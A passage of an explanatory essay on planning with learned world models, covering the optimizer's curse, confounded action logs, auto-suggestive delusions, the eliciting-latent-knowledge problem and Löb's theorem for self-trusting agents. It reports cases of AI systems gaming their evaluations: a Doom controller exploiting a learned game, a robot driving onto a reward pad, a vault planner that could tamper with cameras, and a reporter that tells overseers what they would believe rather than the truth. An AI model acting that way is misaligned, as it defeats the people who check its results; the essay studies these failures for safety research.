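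One reply is that a capable agent would anticipate this problem before searching. If it knows about the optimizer's curse, it will expect an exhaustive search to return a plan that scores well because of a flaw in its own evaluations, so it will search differently. Turner agrees, as long as the agent values the outcome. He thinks such an agent will make mistakes but has no reason to look for them, whereas an agent that values a high score has a strong reason to do so.

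The earlier example with 1,000 plans supports part of this reply. An agent that knew 1% of its forecasts were very unreliable, but not which ones, could do better on average by comparing ten plans instead of a thousand. But it would have to know roughly how common and how large the errors were, and its log contains no evidence about plans unlike those it has tried. Its forecast of how well a search method will work may come from the same predictor. An agent that knows only that wide searches are risky has a reason to be cautious, but can't work out from that how cautious to be.

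It is also unclear how to build the agent that Turner prefers. He published a preliminary sketch in code, which he said left a lot out. The program proposes five changes to a plan, adopts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Over enough rounds, this procedure would also move towards plans with overestimated diamond counts. Any protection would have to come from how the agent generates its proposals, which the sketch leaves to a learned model. In an agent like V-JEPA 2-AC, nothing in the planner represents the cup's real position apart from the predicted hidden states that it scores, so the search favours the highest-scoring plan even if that plan would not put the cup where the designers want it.

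A second reply is that people and machines compare a few plans every day without disaster. Turner agrees with this too. His example is a researcher who happens to be grumpy while considering one of three projects. The researcher may pick the wrong project, but the error will probably be small. For three equally good plans with independent normal errors, the chosen plan is overestimated by less than one standard deviation on average.

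This defence works if the plans are few, ordinary and reversible. A short list gives no protection if the plans on it have already been selected for high scores, for instance by a language model trained to propose plans the predictor rates highly. Even ordinary plans can be a problem if one of them would do permanent damage, because a moderate overestimate may be enough for the agent to choose it.

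Critics also point out that searching for high-scoring plans is useful, and that no equally powerful method is known to be safe. An agent that doesn't search widely might lose to a competitor that does. Turner answers that exhaustive search wastes effort because the agent has to protect its evaluations from plans it never needed to consider. The 1,000-plan example suggests that each side is right under different conditions. Wide search is worth more than twice as much as narrow search when the predictor's errors are of a known and uniform size, but less than narrow search when a few errors are much larger than the agent assumes. Designers can limit the planner to plans that resemble past behaviour or lower the scores of uncertain plans.

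### A game inside a neural network

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains a well-known early demonstration of a search exploiting a learned predictor. The task comes from the video game *Doom*, and the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The training data came from 10,000 recorded games in which the player moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the networks formed a learned version of the game. An evolutionary search then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the learned game, without playing the real one.

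In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the predictor's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

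Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", which controls how much randomness the predictor adds to its predictions. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested each one in 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much scores varied between games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
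| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had nearly perfect scores in the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. Exploitation of the predictor's errors explains only part of this gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the predictor always continues with the most likely kind of event, and the monsters never shoot whatever the controller does. Almost any controller would have scored well, so the search did not favour controllers that could dodge.

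More randomness in the learned game made the tricks less reliable, and controllers trained this way learned to dodge. At a randomness setting of 1.15, they scored higher in the real game than in the learned one, which had become harder. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that controllers learned less.

Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game. A designer who relied on scores in the learned game would have chosen 0.10, the setting whose controller scored lowest of the five in the real game. Choosing a setting this way would again have selected for the predictor's errors.

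### When the predictor prefers the wrong action

In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in single predictions. They tested two recent predictors, LeWM and SMWM, which forecast compressed descriptions of images, on four simulated tasks: moving a point between two rooms, controlling a two-jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a gripper.

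Each test started from a recorded step consisting of a situation, the action taken and the situation that resulted. The researchers treated the recorded result as a goal and used the predictor to compare how well different actions would reach it. For a candidate action a, the error E(a) is the squared distance between the predicted result of a and the recorded result. A planner with the recorded result as its goal would pick the action with the lowest E.

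An ideal predictor would never, on average, prefer another action to the one that was really taken. If μ(a) is the average true result of action a, and a₀ is the recorded action, the average errors satisfy

E(a) − E(a₀) = ‖μ(a) − μ(a₀)‖² ≥ 0.

Another action can tie with a₀ if it leads to the same average result, but it cannot do better. When results are partly random, another action can still do better on a single recorded step by chance.

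The researchers took 10,000 steps per task from the predictors' training data and changed each recorded action slightly in the direction that reduced E fastest. They tried changes of size 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. The altered action often had a lower error than the recorded one. This generally became less common as the change grew, but it remained frequent at 0.25 for several combinations of predictor and task.

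The researchers then ran 1,000 of these preferred alternatives for each predictor, task and size of change, from the same starting point in the simulator. On average, the results differed from the recorded one in every setting, and more so for larger changes. Repeating the original action would have reproduced the recorded result exactly, so the predictors were giving better scores to actions that did worse.

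Some preferred alternatives are to be expected, because a tiny change to the action can usually reduce the error left in an imperfect prediction, as Wang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Such a change may also make little practical difference to the result. The alternatives at 0.25 are harder to dismiss, and they appeared on steps the predictors had seen in training, where forecasts should be most accurate.

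The researchers found better evidence that these misjudgements affect planning when they trained the predictors to avoid them. They searched for a nearby alternative to each recorded action and penalized the predictor if the alternatives had lower errors on average than the real actions. Success rates rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for SMWM on a strict version of the two-room task, from 82.0% to 95.8%. The researchers tested only one trained copy of each predictor and tuned the new penalty for each task, so the smallest gains may be due to luck or tuning.

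The gains were larger when training searched for alternatives that the predictor overrated. With only 5% of the usual training data, SMWM succeeded on 24.0% of attempts at a strict version of the cube task. Comparing each action with a random neighbour raised this to 25.6%, and comparing it with a neighbour that the search had selected raised it to 36.4%.

The same search can help engineers decide which trials to run. In a further experiment, the researchers executed alternatives that the predictor favoured, recorded the actual outcomes and added them to its training data. On both tasks they tried, this improved later planning more than executing the same number of random variations. All these trials ran in simulators, where a failed action does no damage and the experimenter can return to the exact starting point.

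## Asking the predictor the right question

A predictor can fit its training data perfectly and still mislead the planner if it has learned to forecast something other than what the planner needs. For example, the data may show what followed when people took an action, while the planner needs a forecast of what would follow if the agent took it. The predictor may also forecast a sensor reading correctly when the planner needs a forecast of the condition the sensor is meant to measure.

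### Observed actions and chosen actions

Suppose the delivery robot's building has a door that leads through a loading bay. The bay is clear on 600 days out of 1,000. On the other 400, lorries move about in it and crush any parcel that comes through. Human porters hear about the lorries by radio, so they open the door only when they think the bay is clear, and they are rarely wrong. They take one parcel through each time.

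| | Days | Days when porters opened the door | Parcels delivered through the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay clear | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Lorries moving | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 540 |

The log contains the door openings and the deliveries but not the radio messages. A predictor trained on it learns that after someone opens the door, the parcel arrives 96% of the time (540 out of 560). The robot has no radio, so if it opens the door, its parcel arrives only when the bay happens to be clear, which is 60% of the time. If a known route succeeds 80% of the time, the robot will still choose the door, and its regret will be 0.20.

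The 96% is a conditional probability, P(arrives | opened), which describes the cases in which somebody was seen to open the door. The planner needs P(arrives | do(open)), the probability that the parcel arrives if the robot opens the door by its own choice. The "do" marks an intervention. Write θ for the state of the bay, a for opening the door and o for the parcel's arrival. Then

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

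P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ).

Both formulas average the chance of success over clear and busy days. The first weights the two kinds of day by how common they were when porters opened the door (0.96 and 0.04), and the second by how common they are overall (0.60 and 0.40). Statisticians call a factor like θ, which influences both the action and the outcome, a confounder. Confounding can also make an action look worse in the log than it is, as it would if porters used the bay only for parcels that were already late.

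A longer log would not help, because the share of successes would stay at 96%. The log also already includes the action, unlike in the case of the untried shortcut. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved that missing actions and hidden confounders are separate obstacles, and that either can make an action's effect impossible to work out even from unlimited data. To see why, suppose there is a second building where the bay is clear on 96% of days and the porters, who have no radios, open the door at random on 56% of days. On average, its log would match the first building's, with 560 openings and 540 deliveries, but the robot really would succeed 96% of the time there.

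Engineers who obtain the radio records can use the second formula to get the right answer. Without those records, they may be able to use a proxy, a recorded variable correlated with the hidden one, such as the noise level near the bay. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use proxies to correct a predictor's reward estimates, provided the relationship between the proxies and the hidden factor meets certain mathematical conditions. A direct trial needs fewer assumptions. The robot could open the door on 20 randomly chosen days. About 12 parcels would arrive if the true chance of arrival were 60%, and about 19 if it were 96%. Yu constructs a set of two-action problems in which one well-chosen trial can remove a regret that no amount of observation could.

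Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, measured how large the error can get in a simulated system by increasing the influence of a hidden confounder from zero to full strength. As the confounder's influence grew, the squared error of a predictor trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309 when an agent intervened. The error of a predictor given the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. In a separate test, the gap between the two predictors fell by about half as the observed action revealed more about the confounder.

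Song and Cai's results on agent benchmarks are harder to interpret. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an agent succeeded 38% of the time with no predictor, 33% with an ordinary sequence predictor, and 55% with their causal method. But their method also checks whether an action's prerequisites hold and makes the agent revise actions that fail the check, so the gain may not come from better forecasts. On a set of household tasks, the success rate was 41.8% with no predictor and only 42.5% with a predictor given the true causal structure.

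Some robot systems generate a likely future from the current situation and then infer which action goes with it, instead of predicting what each candidate action would lead to. Yu showed that if such a system fits its demonstrations perfectly, it takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrators did in the same recorded situation. It may imitate well, but its forecasts do not show how one action compares with another.

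### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

Confusing the two kinds of probability can also distort what an agent believes after it has acted. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always holds the prize. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is.

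Repeated choices can make the delusion worse. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent trained on these demonstrations starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so its belief in machine 3 should fall to about 8%. But the demonstrator would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. An agent that treats its own choice as if the demonstrator had made it therefore multiplies the odds on machine 3 against each other machine by 6 as well as by 1/3. The odds double, and its belief rises to 33%.

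The correct update leaves out the factor for the choice:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

In one run of 20 plays, the deluded agent chose machine 3 nineteen times, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. In all three runs with the correct update, the agent tried several machines and ended up playing mostly machine 1.

Whether an agent recovers from a wrong belief depends on which evidence is stronger. In the slot-machine game, a false belief can sustain itself if the demonstrator's preference for the best machine (6 to 1) outweighs the evidence from a single play (3 to 1). This helps explain a result in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), which varied the reliability of the demonstrator and of the feedback in a similar game. After 2,000 plays, an agent trained only on demonstrations either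 matched the demonstrator or did significantly worse, in some cases by endlessly repeating its first choice. A slight change in the settings could switch it from one outcome to the other, so good performance in one setting gives little reason to expect it in the next.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the problem could arise in driving. Human drivers slow down when they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car that learned from them but has no forecast might take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. Language models can make a similar mistake. If a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, the guess becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words, and the model may then treat Maxwell's authorship as established.

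The delusion does not arise if the agent can observe everything that influenced both the demonstrator's choices and the outcomes. If it cannot, a larger model or more recordings will not remove the delusion. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have an expert who knows the hidden facts name the right action in each situation the agent's own actions lead to. The agent learns from the expert's answers, but its own actions stay in the record, so it learns that they are not evidence about those facts.

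Experts are not always available for this. Vuorio and colleagues instead let the agent explore and learn to infer the hidden factor from how its surroundings respond. They also proved that recordings alone can be enough, but the proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length. It also requires that the hidden factor never change within a recording and that every action recur in every situation.

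### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, showed that an agent can also lose the delusion by retraining on its own actions and their results. In their test, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The first ten positions are the same in every game and the last five vary. The model was trained on recordings of experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to expect the lock to open once the switches had been flipped. Douglas and colleagues then trained it further on its own games, labelling the games in which it had not found the code as failures. A measure of the gap between its forecasts and the truth fell from 1.386 to 0.177. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still could not know the last five positions.

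Retraining works because the agent chose these actions without the hidden knowledge, so in its own records P(θ | a) equals P(θ), and the two formulas for the loading bay give the same answer. If the robot opened the door on 560 days regardless of the lorries, about 336 parcels would arrive, and a predictor trained on those trips would forecast the correct 60%. If the trips were instead added to the porters' log, the combined data would show 876 deliveries from 1,120 openings, and the predictor would forecast 78% unless it could tell who had opened the door.

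The second failure Douglas and colleagues analyse concerns the agent's future actions. They call it predictor-policy incoherence, and it can occur even when the data contain no hidden facts about the environment. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses. The best first choice is a diamond, provided the player continues with diamonds.

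Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, and half of those who start with a heart do. Among winning games, one third therefore start with a diamond. If an agent chooses its moves with the probabilities the model predicts for winners, it will start with a diamond only a third of the time, even though after a diamond it would always play the other two moves correctly. The model's forecast for the first move is based on players who make the later moves at random.

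Retraining on the agent's own winning games gradually corrects this, because those games show how well the agent itself does after starting with a diamond. Each round of retraining doubles the odds that the agent starts with one.

| Agent | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random players' games | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
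| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges to an optimal policy in tasks of limited length that end in success or failure, as long as the starting policy gives every action some chance. They tried it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. Counting a draw as half a win, the agent's score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Their measure of incoherence fell and then rose, which is compatible with the theory, since it guarantees a decline only in the long run. They did not test full-scale language models.

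In the card game, a planner could avoid the mistake without retraining the predictor by having it predict the outcome of the whole plan. Even the random players' games show that three diamonds always win. This is harder for an agent that replans after every step, because it would have to predict its own later choices.

### Sensor readings and facts

A predictor can describe the effect of an intervention correctly and still lead the planner to a bad action. Suppose the delivery robot's reward comes from a pressure pad at reception, which registers a delivery when something heavy rests on it. If the robot carries the parcel to reception, the pad will register a delivery with probability 0.90, and the parcel will arrive with the same probability. If the robot leaves the parcel behind and drives onto the pad itself, the pad will register a delivery with probability 0.99. A perfect predictor of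 the pad would give both figures, and the planner would choose to drive onto the pad.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a harder version in which people cannot tell that anything is wrong. An AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the planner searches for sequences with high predicted ratings. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

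If the predictor forecasts the video correctly, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how developers could train an AI system to report such information, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge.

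Two very different reporters could pass this training. One, the "direct translator", translates the predictor's information about the diamond's location into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers as long as people judge correctly. When a plan would fool people, the human simulator answers that the diamond is there, while the direct translator answers that it is gone. Using the human simulator would therefore leave the planner with as much incentive to choose tampering as it had without a reporter.

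Mistakes in the training answers make the bad reporter, the human simulator, more likely. If people get 50 of 10,000 answers wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 99.5% of the training answers and a perfect human simulator matches all of them, so ordinary training would favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder, but they don't want to depend on them because a more capable planner might find a way to fool them all. They also found it plausible at first that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already models what is going on. But translation could be difficult. The predictor might represent the vault as a list of what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". That translation is simple, but nobody knows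 how hard it would be for a predictor whose concepts are very different from human ones.

### Research on eliciting latent knowledge since 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. In 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues gave a formal account of the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthfulness (giving the true answer) from honesty (giving the answer the system itself considers most probable). They then prove two results about systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback until they earn the best feedback possible.

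If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every such system ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers. This holds for any training method that doesn't favor one system over another when both perform equally well. As in the example of the two buildings with the same log, the honest system and the simulator behave identically wherever the developers can check.

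The second result does not show that dishonest systems are likely, or rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations or favour honest systems for reasons other than performance. Friedl and colleagues propose no such method. Their proofs assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not cover the translation problem, which could add to the difficulty.

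Experimenters mostly study language models that demonstrably hold information they do not report. *MechELK* (2026) uses, among other tests, "quirky" models that researchers have trained to answer factual questions wrongly while keeping the knowledge needed to answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that were censored for reasons other than research, and trains probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect untruthful answers. Researchers can score a method in these tests because they already have the right answers. The vault is harder because nobody can supply the right answer for a plan that fools everyone.

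*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to bridge this gap. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is for each example, and that quality varies. After training, they ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The method works only if the model extends the pattern beyond the best evaluator it was trained with, and Friedl and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume it will.

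### What an assessor should ask

The assessor should find out whose actions are in the data. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment, the recorded player moved at random, so its moves carried no information about hidden facts, and predicting what follows an observed move was the same as predicting what follows a chosen one. Recordings of human experts or other AI agents need more care because their moves may carry such information. If the data mix several sources, the assessor should check whether the predictor receives a label for who acted. The later steps of a plan matter too, because a forecast for the first step may assume that the recorded actors will take the rest.

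*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that people generally assume the recorded actors had the same sensors as the agent, although they may have had better ones. An assessor can list everything the actors could see, hear or look up, and compare the list with the agent's inputs. A radio message about lorries, for example, would be on the list but not among the agent's inputs. If such information affects the outcome, the engineers have to add it to the data or test the action with the agent making the choice.

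The assessor should establish which variable the predictor forecasts. It might be whether the parcel arrives, what a pressure pad reads, or what a person thinks of a video. If it is a reading or an opinion, the assessor should look for plans that would change it without changing whether the parcel arrives, and find another way to check the arrival, such as having someone at reception count the parcels. When nobody can check a plan's results, asking the predictor is not yet a reliable substitute for checking.

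## When the agent must reason about itself

So far, the delivery robot has compared routes without including itself among the things in the building that it must predict. But its later decisions affect whether a parcel arrives, and so does the time it spends planning, since a lift may leave while the robot is still comparing routes. A predictor that covers everything relevant to a delivery therefore has to cover the robot too.

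*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts on it only through the controller, he can hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. Her choice is also a fact about that world. She compares several actions but will take only one, and if she knows herself well enough, she may be able to work out which.

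Much of the theory of ideal agents describes agents like Alexei. AIXI, the theoretical agent that can get stuck on a bad prior, considers every computable environment but is not computable. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI, so the realizability assumption fails. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the most direct fix, which is to use a single predictor for both the agent's actions and its observations. They show that this predictor can fail to learn even an environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

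### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about what it would get in each case and takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would give it nothing.

One retelling of the problem replaces the notes with routes. A driverless car has to arrive as early as possible. The fast route would get it there at 1 pm and the slow route at 2 pm. The car has an accurate road map and an accurate description of its own decision program, which works like this:

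1. List every sentence of the form "if the car takes the fast route, it arrives at x, and if it takes the slow route, it arrives at y", where x and y can each be 1, 2 or 3 pm. There are nine such sentences.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Go through the sentences in order, searching for a proof of each one from the map and the description of the program. Give up on a sentence after checking every proof of up to a million characters.
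4. On finding a proof, stop and take the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

The program seems cautious, because it acts only on what it has proved. Now suppose the shuffle happens to put the following sentence first. Call it S: "If the car takes the fast route, it arrives at 3 pm, and if it takes the slow route, it arrives at 2 pm." The map shows that the fast route takes less time, yet the car can prove S:

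1. Assume that S has a proof within the length limit.
2. The program checks S first, so it will find that proof and stop. The slow route has the earlier time in S, so the car will take the slow route.
3. By the map, the car will then arrive at 2 pm. The part of S about the slow route is therefore true.
4. The car will not take the fast route. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. The part of S about the fast route is therefore also true.
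5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if S has a proof, then S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
7. The program finds the proof of S, and the car takes the slow route and arrives an hour late.

Each of these steps is logically valid, and S is true in the logician's sense because the car never takes the fast route. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because their agent always takes the five dollars if it searches for long enough. If proof length has a fixed limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs, and a limit of a million characters might be too low.

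The order of the list matters. If the shuffle had put "fast route, 1 pm; slow route, 2 pm" first, the same reasoning would have proved that sentence, and the car would have taken the fast route. The argument works only for sentences that become true when the car acts on them. It can't prove "fast route, 3 pm; slow route, 1 pm", because a car that acted on that sentence would take the slow route and arrive at 2 pm, not 1 pm.

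### What the failure depends on

The car goes wrong because its program treats the logician's "if" as a forecast. When a passenger asks when the car would arrive by the fast route, the answer depends on the road, whichever route the car will choose. But the truth of a logician's "if" statement depends on that choice, which the car can reason about because it has a description of its own program.

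Engineers could avoid the problem by estimating each route's arrival time from distance and traffic, then picking the earliest. One reason to build the car differently is that its own behaviour affects when it arrives. If it takes left turns quickly and right turns slowly, a good forecast has to account for that. The predictor should therefore use facts about how the car drives, but not about which route it will pick.

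Many learned predictors meet this requirement by design. In V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, the planner feeds each candidate movement into the predictor, and the predictor has no description of the planner. Löb's theorem also does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. The seven-step proof therefore doesn't carry over to a predictor that uses probabilities.

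A related problem does carry over. If an agent evaluates an action a by conditional probability, its forecast of an outcome o is

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take action a, the probability of any outcome given a is 0/0, which is undefined. A neural network will still output a number, but the agent's experience doesn't guarantee that the number is accurate.

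If the agent is almost certain that it won't take action a, the forecast for a depends on the rare occasions when it does. Suppose a robot enters the service corridor on one day in a thousand, and nine times out of ten it does so because its navigation has failed. It delivers 10% of parcels through the corridor when its navigation has failed and 90% when its navigation works. A predictor trained on the robot's log forecasts a success rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. The robot therefore stays on the known route, which succeeds half the time, even on days when its navigation works. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such a misjudgement can remove the feedback that would have corrected it.

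As at the loading bay, trials on randomly chosen days would correct the forecast, here to about 90%. Predictors that read text about the agent, such as language models given the agent's instructions and past decisions, probably need such trials more than V-JEPA 2-AC does, because they have more information for guessing what the agent will do.

### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

Löb's theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. In plain words, the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Logicians write □P for "P has a proof", and the theorem is then

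□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose the system has already proved "if P has a proof, then P is true".

1. Assume that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. L and "L has a proof" together imply P, so P has a proof.
3. By the starting assumption, P is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove "if L has a proof, then P is true". This is L itself, so L now has a proof.
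5. L has a proof, and if L has a proof then P is true. The system has therefore proved P.

A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound. If it could, it could prove "if '0 = 1' has a proof, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. A formal system's proof of its own reliability would show that the system is inconsistent, which is worse than providing no evidence.

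In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose agent A builds a successor, B, which acts only after proving that its action will achieve A's goal. A cannot know in advance which proofs B will find, since otherwise it would not need B. To approve B's design, A therefore has to show that any statement B might prove is true. If B uses the same logic as A, then A has to prove that its own logic is sound, which is impossible by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded that such an agent can formally trust only successors whose reasoning is strictly weaker than its own.

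A can get round this for a while by adding an axiom that its basic logic is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses the basic logic, but not a copy of itself, because the copy also uses the extra axiom. With a stack of ten such axioms, A could start a line of ten generations, each with a weaker logic than the one before, but a designer who wants a system to improve itself needs the logic to get stronger. The same problem affects a single agent that has to rely on its own future conclusions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored ways round it that change the logic or the rule for when the agent may act.

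### Replies to the obstacle

Some critics think the obstacle is misdescribed. People reason successfully even though they cannot prove from first principles that their reasoning matches the world. The symbols in a logic have no meaning until someone links them to things, and no proof within the logic can guarantee that the link is right. A chess program whose rules leave out castling can make flawless deductions from them and still be wrong about a game. On this view, an agent should treat the soundness of its reasoning as a belief to test against experience, and it can accept a successor's proofs for the same reason it accepts its own.

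The critics still have to explain how this belief would change what the agent does. If it becomes an axiom, the agent gains a stronger logic with which it can again approve only weaker ones. The belief could instead become a rule for acting, such as "act on any valid proof in this logic, whoever found it". Löb's theorem does not prevent this, and A could use the rule to delegate the search for proofs to B and check the results. But A would then be trusting only the proofs it had checked, with no guarantee about anything else B might do. A forecast is also harder to check than a proof, because A can verify a proof line by line, but no such procedure exists for a forecast about an untried corridor.

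Another reply uses probability instead of proof. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by betting at those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors have a kind of self-trust. Given that its later self will assign a statement a probability above 90%, the inductor assigns it a probability of at least about 90% now. It avoids the obstacle because it never treats its later self as certain to be right.

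This guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet done enough computation. The result also concerns mathematical statements, so it does not show that forecasts about untried actions are accurate.

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximize expected utility, which is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. They look for conditions under which such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which means that it chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In situation o, it takes the action a with the highest value of E[utility | "my response to o is a"], using the probabilities it had before observing o. Their main theorem is that this agent never strictly prefers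 a self-modifying action to all its other options, given five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation and does not trigger further modifications.
- The environment neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such. Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as pretending to do so and responding in the new way anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best choice it could fix in advance.
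- The action that looks best in the other situation, considered alone, is also part of the best combination of actions.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will choose, but it need not know which action the rule will select.

The proof compares the self-modification with leaving the later choice open. Forcing a particular action in the later situation is worth no more than forcing the best one, and the agent already expects its later self to do at least that well, so it gains nothing from the self-modification.

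Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge the weak points. The third assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs probabilities that can refer to themselves, and the known framework for these is too demanding to run on a real computer.

All the expectations in the theorem are the agent's own, so an agent that overrates its later choices easily satisfies the third assumption. The optimizer's curse makes such overestimates likely. The theorem describes when an agent would choose not to modify itself, and an agent with a badly wrong predictor can meet the theorem's conditions.

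### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the outcome by influencing people. Suppose the robot's forecast for the shortcut appears on a screen in the porters' room. If the forecast is 50% or higher, a porter holds the fire door open, and 90% of parcels get through. If it is lower, nobody holds the door, and 10% get through. The known route succeeds half the time.

| Forecast on the screen | Porter at the door | True success rate of the shortcut | Robot's choice | Deliveries per 1,000 parcels |
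|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 90% | Shortcut | 900 |
| 10% | No | 10% | Known route | 500 |

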